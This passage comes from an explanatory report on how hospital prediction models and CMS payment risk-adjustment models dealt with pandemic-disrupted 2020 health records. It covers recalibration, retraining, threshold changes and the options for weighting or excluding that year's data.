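The 2017–2021 data combine the pandemic with three ordinary years, so these figures can't show how the models performed in 2020. Guo and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, which trained models on data from 2009 to 2019 and tested them on admissions from 2020 to August 2021. For predictions of long stays and intensive care, switching to the pretrained version corrected more classifications than it made wrong. But it did the same for patients from 2009 to 2012, so the pretrained version may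 simply be a better model in general. Everyone in the study was also in the hospital, where staff had just examined them. A pretrained model might have had more trouble with outpatients who had stopped coming.

Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, used far more pandemic data. They pretrained a model on Boston hospital stays from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on stays at the University of Chicago from March 2020 to March 2022. Performance could drop seriously when they used the model in Chicago without changes. Further training on about 7,000 hospital stays, from the first 5% of Chicago patients to enter the data, helped reduce the loss.

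This test can't separate the effect of the pandemic from the effect of changing hospitals, which was probably large. Records of a patient's first 24 hours averaged about 97 entries in Boston and 405 in Chicago. An automatic check for unusual patients flagged 9% of the test stays in Boston and 48% in Chicago. A model used only in Boston would presumably have needed much less adjustment.

Other new methods have yet to be tested on the pandemic. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes a model that learns to give similar summaries of records from before and after a change. The researchers studied the US switch to new diagnosis codes in October 2015, which renamed diagnoses but did not remove them. The full model had an AUC of 0.619, compared with 0.603 to 0.606 when they removed one of its parts.

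### Retrain, recalibrate, move the threshold or switch off

The ways a hospital could have responded in 2020 differed most in how long they would have taken. The dates below are estimates for a model that uses the past 30 days of data to predict events over the next three months.

| Response | New data needed | Earliest date | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | None | Same day | Clinicians lose all its predictions |
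| Move the alert threshold | A week or two of scores | April 2020 | Ranking of patients, calibration |
| Recalibrate | Outcomes for perhaps 100 to 400 events | July 2020 | Ranking of patients |
| Retrain | Outcomes for many more patients | August 2020 or later | Mismatch when care recovers |

A hospital can switch off a model if it judges that the alerts are no longer useful, even without evidence about the model's accuracy. Michigan switched off its sepsis alert on that basis in April 2020. Switching off most of the models that researchers followed through the year would have been an overreaction, since they still ranked patients nearly as well as before.

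A hospital can move the threshold almost as quickly if it wants to keep the number of alerts steady. In Pennsylvania, the team could have lowered the 10% threshold until the model flagged 35% of visits again, as it had before the pandemic. The VA's percentile score does this automatically. But keeping the number of alerts steady is only right if patients are about as sick as before, and the Pennsylvania death rate also fell. A lower threshold would also have done little for the patients without blood tests. Most had predicted risks of less than 2%, so a threshold low enough to include them would have flagged a huge number of others.

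Recalibrating a model requires outcome data, but only to estimate one or two numbers. With 100 events, a hospital can estimate the overall level of risk to within about 20%, and with 400, to within about 10%. Recalibration is much safer for models that predict deaths than for those that predict diagnoses, because doctors recorded diagnoses less often when patients stayed away.

Retraining needs the most data, because a model with 15,000 features has thousands of weights to estimate. It also takes long enough that conditions can change again before the new model is in use. A team that started in August with the May 1 rows would have trained on features from April, when outpatient visits were at their lowest, and deployed the model as visits were approaching their old level. The Munich group's attempt to add first-wave data to its surgical model is weak evidence that training on data from the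 disruption could do harm. Pretraining may reduce the data needed. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* notes that recent pretrained models for health records need fewer labeled examples to adapt to a new task.

Frequent retraining also risks teaching a model from outcomes that earlier predictions changed. If a model warns doctors about a patient and they save the patient's life, the record shows a high-risk patient who survived. A new model trained on enough of these records may underestimate the risk to similar patients. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation in which intensive care models impaired their own later performance and that of other models. The 2021 review by Guo and colleagues cites a simulation in which refitting on all available data gave better protection against such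 feedback. Retraining also faces a legal obstacle because, as Subasri and colleagues note, current rules do not clearly define which parts of a medical AI system a developer may change after authorization.

A team with some new outcomes can choose a repair using a procedure by Davis and colleagues, which the review describes. The procedure compares leaving a model alone, recalibrating it and refitting it, then selects the simplest option that performs about as well as the more complex ones. It tends to select bigger changes when calibration has become much worse or when there is more new data. After only a few months of disrupted care, many hospitals would probably have had too little data to justify more than recalibration.

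Preparation before 2020 would have helped more than any of these responses. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* recommends that hospitals combine preventive measures with ways to respond to problems. For models that depend on routine care, one preventive measure is a look-back of a year or more. Another is to withhold a score when the tests it depends on are missing, much as City of Hope's model does. In Pennsylvania, a note reading "no recent blood tests" would have been more useful to an oncologist than a predicted risk of 1.3%, and it would have required no new outcome data.

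## Should records from 2020 be used to train later models?

Whether to train later models on 2020 records depends mainly on how much of a patient's history the model uses and what it predicts. US officials kept 2020 at full weight in one payment model, which uses a whole year of diagnoses to predict that year's costs, after finding that most of its coefficients had barely changed. That result is weak evidence for including 2020 in a model that uses only the past 30 days of records or predicts first diagnoses, because the disruption affected both much more directly.

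Leaving out 2020 shrinks the training data, which matters most for rare outcomes. It also removes the first large set of remote visits, a change in care that lasted. Including the year teaches a model some associations that may not hold in later years. For example, a model could learn that patients without recent blood tests are about as sick as untested patients were in 2020.

Parikh and colleagues, whose cancer model in Pennsylvania flagged fewer of the patients who later died, advise teams to consider retraining on data from the pandemic. In the journal version of their study, they also urge care with inputs from that period. Both recommendations make sense for a model that predicts death, because hospitals can still use registries to find out who died in 2020, but the blood tests that should have preceded those deaths are often missing.

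### How 2020 reaches models trained on other years

A developer who deletes every row dated 2020 has not removed the year, because later rows look back on it.

| What the model reads | First prediction date with no 2020 records |
|---|---|
| Past 30 days | January 31, 2021 |
| Past 365 days | January 1, 2022 |
| Past three years | January 1, 2024 |
| Whole history | Never |

Rows dated before 2020 can also include data from that year if their outcome windows extend into it. With monthly rows and a three-month outcome window, the last row without 2020 data is dated October 1, 2019.

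Diagnoses missed in 2020 can also distort later data used to train models of first diagnoses. Ji and colleagues used three years of history to exclude people who already had a condition. Someone whose diabetes was missed in 2020 and diagnosed in 2022 would not be excluded and would count as a new case. A model trained on 2022 records could therefore learn a rate inflated by the backlog, even though that year's records look normal.

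### Full weight in the model for individual and small-group insurance

Under the Affordable Care Act, money moves from health plans with healthier-than-average members to plans with sicker ones. CMS calculates each member's risk score by adding up coefficients for age and sex, diagnoses and, for adults, certain drugs. It estimates the coefficients separately on each of three years of claims and averages them, so each year counts for a third.

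For the 2024 model, the three most recent years available were 2018 to 2020. CMS compared 2020 with 2019 in the Federal Register (2022). Spending per member dropped sharply between March and April 2020, but the total for the year was similar to 2019. Spending on preventive care fell notably and spending on drugs rose. The number of members with at least one diagnosis that counts toward the score was fairly stable, and so were the coefficients for those diagnoses.

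According to CMS, a coefficient reflects the cost of treating a condition, regardless of how many people are treated. If 20% fewer members receive a diagnosis but treatment costs the same for each of them, the coefficient does not change. This is close to covariate shift, the situation in which an unusual year harms training least.

The exception was the age and sex coefficients, which cover spending that no scored diagnosis accounts for. They fell for older adults, especially women, and CMS thinks the likely cause was a drop in discretionary care. Missed diagnoses should have raised these coefficients, because sick people without a diagnosis code raise average spending among everyone without one. For older women, the drop in spending evidently outweighed any such effect.

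CMS considered six ways to handle the year:

| Option for the 2024 model | Main drawback, according to CMS |
|---|---|
| Use 2018–2020 equally | Carries the unusual age and sex coefficients forward |
| Give 2020 less weight | No obvious way to choose the weight; also dampens changes unrelated to the pandemic |
| Add 2017 as a fourth year | Older data; also dampens unrelated changes |
| Drop 2020 only for adult age and sex coefficients | Coefficients depend on one another |
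| Use 2017–2019, or keep the 2023 coefficients | Older costs and patterns of care |
| Use only 2018 and 2019 | Older data; each remaining year counts for half |

CMS first proposed the fourth option. Several commenters objected that the coefficients from a single year belong together, and CMS later agreed. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that a diagnosis adds 0.50 to the score and an age group adds 0.20 in both 2018 and 2019, and that in 2020 the figures are 0.44 and 0.26. A patient in that age group with the diagnosis scores 0.70 every year. Averaging both figures over the three years gives 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. Dropping 2020 for age alone gives 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68, which is too low for all three years.

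CMS's *2024 Final Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters* adopted the first option, with no exceptions. CMS had re-examined the age and sex coefficients and found the changes small. The coefficients differed from those in the 2023 model by a median of 3.6% with 2020 data included and 2.0% without it. In earlier years, the typical change from one model to the next had been 16.1%.

Comparing against that last figure makes the effect of 2020 look smaller, because CMS also redesigned the model during those years, for instance by adding drug categories in 2018. Averaging also hides part of the effect. Including 2020 moved the averaged coefficients by a median of 2.7%, but the year counts for only a third of the average, so the 2020 coefficients must have differed from the average of the other two years by roughly three times as much, or 8%. This is still a modest change for the most disrupted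 part of the model.

One commenter suggested finding the anomalies in the 2020 records, fixing them and refitting the model. CMS replied that it could see when a code became rarer, but could not tell whether a given member had put off care or what care that member would otherwise have received. Hospitals have the same problem when they try to fill in missing features.

CMS had earlier made a narrower exception for one drug, hydroxychloroquine, which normally treats lupus and rheumatoid arthritis but which doctors also prescribed for COVID-19. Because of concerns about this off-label use, CMS estimated the 2022 model's coefficients for the affected drug category from 2016 and 2017 data alone, according to the Federal Register. It later removed hydroxychloroquine from the category. When a distortion has such a specific cause, a developer can remove the affected input and still use the rest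 of that year's records.

### Objections in later years

The 2025 model used data from 2019 to 2021, and the 2026 model used 2020 to 2022. Some commenters opposed both choices because of the pandemic. CMS answered that neither 2020 nor 2021 was unusual enough to leave out and that averaging three years would even out the differences. The averaging argument had become weaker by then, because two of the three years in each model came from the height of the pandemic.

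CMS had a better reason to keep the 2020 records because of telemedicine. According to the Federal Register (2024), claims with telehealth services rose by 3,681% between 2019 and 2020, and then by another 1.25% in 2021. CMS expected use in 2025 to settle between the 2019 and pandemic levels, so a mix of data from the three years seemed a reasonable guide.

One commenter on the 2026 model pointed out that the models explained less of the variation in costs in the 2022 data than in data from earlier years. CMS called the decrease slight and within the expected range, and said it would keep monitoring it (Federal Register, 2025). A later year can evidently be harder to fit than an earlier pandemic year.

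According to CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026), the 2027 model uses data from 2021 to 2023. Data from 2020 therefore affected payments from 2024 through 2026, then dropped out on the regular schedule without any decision to exclude them.

These decisions are good evidence about annual models of cost, but much weaker evidence about other models. If a member postponed a visit from April to September, the diagnosis is still in the 2020 data, but a model with 30-day features would have missed it for months. In its published reasons, CMS also compares coefficients rather than how well models trained with and without 2020 data predict costs in later years, which a hospital would want to know.

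### Medicare Advantage still relies on 2018 and 2019

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that Medicare pays to cover its members. The payments depend on a model called CMS-HCC, which uses one year's diagnoses to predict the next year's spending. According to an April fact sheet from CMS (2026), the model was trained on 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending in Original Medicare, the government-run program.

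A design like this would use 2020 data in two pairs of years. It would pair 2019 diagnoses with the disrupted spending of 2020, and 2020 diagnoses with spending during the recovery in 2021. The last pair entirely from before the pandemic is 2018 diagnoses with 2019 spending.

In January, CMS (2026) proposed moving to 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending, which would have skipped 2020. Many commenters asked for a delay or a gradual transition, and others opposed the new model. CMS kept the current model for 2027 to give insurers more time to adjust, since that model's phase-in had finished only in 2026 (*Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates*, 2026). Payments in 2027 will therefore depend on relationships learned from diagnoses that are nine years old.

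Avoiding 2020 data has not protected the CMS model from later changes. CMS considers the model still accurate but "waning in its ability to predict current costs". The proposed update would have lowered the weights for lung and kidney conditions by 14.3% each and raised those for neurological conditions by 13.0%. CMS attributes the differences mainly to more intensive coding of diagnoses between 2019 and 2024, to which the pandemic, new technology and new payment incentives all contributed.

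The 2024 data were also distorted. High spending that year on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds, helped raise the proposed weight for skin conditions by 42.9%. When CMS cut the prices of these products by 90% in the data and refitted the model, the increase shrank to 9.5%. The distortion in this one group of conditions was far larger than the typical change CMS found in the ACA model's 2020 age and sex coefficients. CMS could correct it because it knew which prices to adjust, but no one can add the visits that patients skipped in 2020.

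### The pandemic in the payment trend

The disruption in 2020 still had some effect on Medicare Advantage payments. Average risk scores in Original Medicare tend to rise over time, so CMS projects the average for the payment year and divides everyone's score by it, which means a higher projection lowers payments.

CMS proposed to fit a straight line through the average scores from 2021 to 2025. The 2021 scores reflect diagnoses from 2020 and averaged only 0.968. The average rose to 0.992 in 2022 and 1.045 by 2025. Insurers objected that by starting from the low point, CMS would mistake a recovery for lasting growth. CMS agreed to drop 2021 for the 2027 calculation, which lowered the projection from 1.083 to 1.079 and raised payments by about 0.4%. It refused to return to the pre-pandemic growth rate of around 1% a year because scores had risen by 2% in the latest year.

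Records from 2020 can cause larger errors at the start or end of a trend line than in the middle of a large training set. A hospital that projects admissions or alert volumes from data starting in 2020 could therefore misjudge the trend.

### Which remote visits count

Medicare Advantage counts a diagnosis only if it comes from a face-to-face encounter, which includes live video but not telephone calls. From 2027, CMS will use billing codes to filter out diagnoses that come only from audio services. It describes this as enforcing existing guidance.

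Critics argued that people in rural and underserved areas rely on the telephone, so the rule could make them look healthier than they are. CMS puts the average effect on risk scores at 0.00%. A large effect on total payments is therefore very unlikely, but the rule could still affect the few members who have only telephone visits. Patients can receive care, and even a diagnosis, that doesn't appear in a model's training data. Training on more recent years does not fix this if the data source leaves out telephone diagnoses.

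### Hospital quality measures

Medicare also judges hospitals using models that adjust for how sick each hospital's patients are before comparing readmissions or deaths. For these models, it has to choose which patients to include as well as which years. CMS will include patients with a main or secondary diagnosis of COVID-19 in seven measures under the hospital payment rule for fiscal year 2026, according to RISE's *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals*.

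Training a model to cover patients with a COVID-19 diagnosis requires some pandemic-era data, because records from 2019 can't show how much the diagnosis adds to a patient's risk. Records from 2020 are also a poor guide to that risk, since vaccines and better treatments came later, so recent records are the most useful for this purpose.

The same rule shortens the period for measuring readmissions from three years to two, as BDO's *5 Key Updates in the Medicare FY26 IPPS and LTCH PPS* reports. With annual updates, an abnormal year then affects two rounds of results instead of three. The shorter period also covers fewer patients per hospital, which makes the results noisier.

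### Models pretrained on whole histories

Excluding records from 2020 is harder for pretrained models, because they learn from the order and timing of everything in a patient's record. Removing the year from each history would leave a gap that looks like a year without care.

The Stanford and Boston–Chicago tests do not settle whether to include records from 2020, because neither Guo and colleagues nor Burkhart and colleagues compared pretraining with and without those records.

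One possible compromise is to keep the 2020 entries as input but not train the model to predict them. A patient's stroke in June 2020 would still be part of the history the model uses, but the model would not learn how often strokes led to follow-up visits that summer. Visits that never happened would still have an effect, since the model would use the sparser histories to predict events in 2021.

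### Between keeping the year and dropping it

Because US outpatient visits had largely recovered by the fall of 2020, a developer could remove only the rows whose features or outcomes overlap with that spring and summer, instead of all of 2020. This works best with short windows, because with a 365-day look-back it would remove rows well into 2021.

**Give 2020 less weight.** If a model averages coefficients from 2018, 2019 and 2020, and 2020 has weight w while the others have weight 1, the result is

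c = (c₂₀₁₈ + c₂₀₁₉ + w · c₂₀₂₀) / (2 + w)

Suppose a coefficient is 8% lower in 2020 than in the other two years. Including 2020 at full weight lowers the three-year average by 2.7%, and including it at half weight lowers the average by 1.6%. CMS objected that it had no obvious way to choose the weight. That objection was fair in December 2022, but a developer today can try several weights and keep the one whose model best predicts 2024.

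Developers can keep the 2020 records and add a feature that equals 1 for rows from the disrupted months and 0 otherwise. The model can then learn a different overall risk for that period, and the developer sets the feature to 0 for new patients. In a logistic regression, this feature would account for the overall drop in colonoscopies but not for a change in which patients had them. To capture that change, the model also needs combined features such as "disrupted months and screening age". Estimating the effect of each one uses some of the information in the 2020 records, which leaves less for improving the rest of the model.

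A marker like this is useful only when there are enough data on both sides of it. CMS uses one to project scores for Medicare's drug plans from average scores for 2020 to 2024, but only the 2020 score reflects diagnoses from before the pandemic. The marker fits that score exactly, so the other four determine the slope, just as they would if the 2020 score were left out.

For rows from 2021, a 365-day look-back window includes months of disrupted care, so it no longer offers the protection it gave the headache model in 2020. Lengthening the window to two years would recover some of the older diagnoses, but it could also count resolved problems as current.

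A developer can train one version of the model with records from 2020 and one without, then compare them on patients from 2024 or 2025. The comparison should include calibration and sensitivity as well as AUC, with separate results for patients who mostly use remote care. If the two versions perform equally well, leaving out the 2020 records is simpler, since a team with several years of newer records has little need for them. For a rare outcome, or one that takes five years to develop, the extra cases may be worth keeping.
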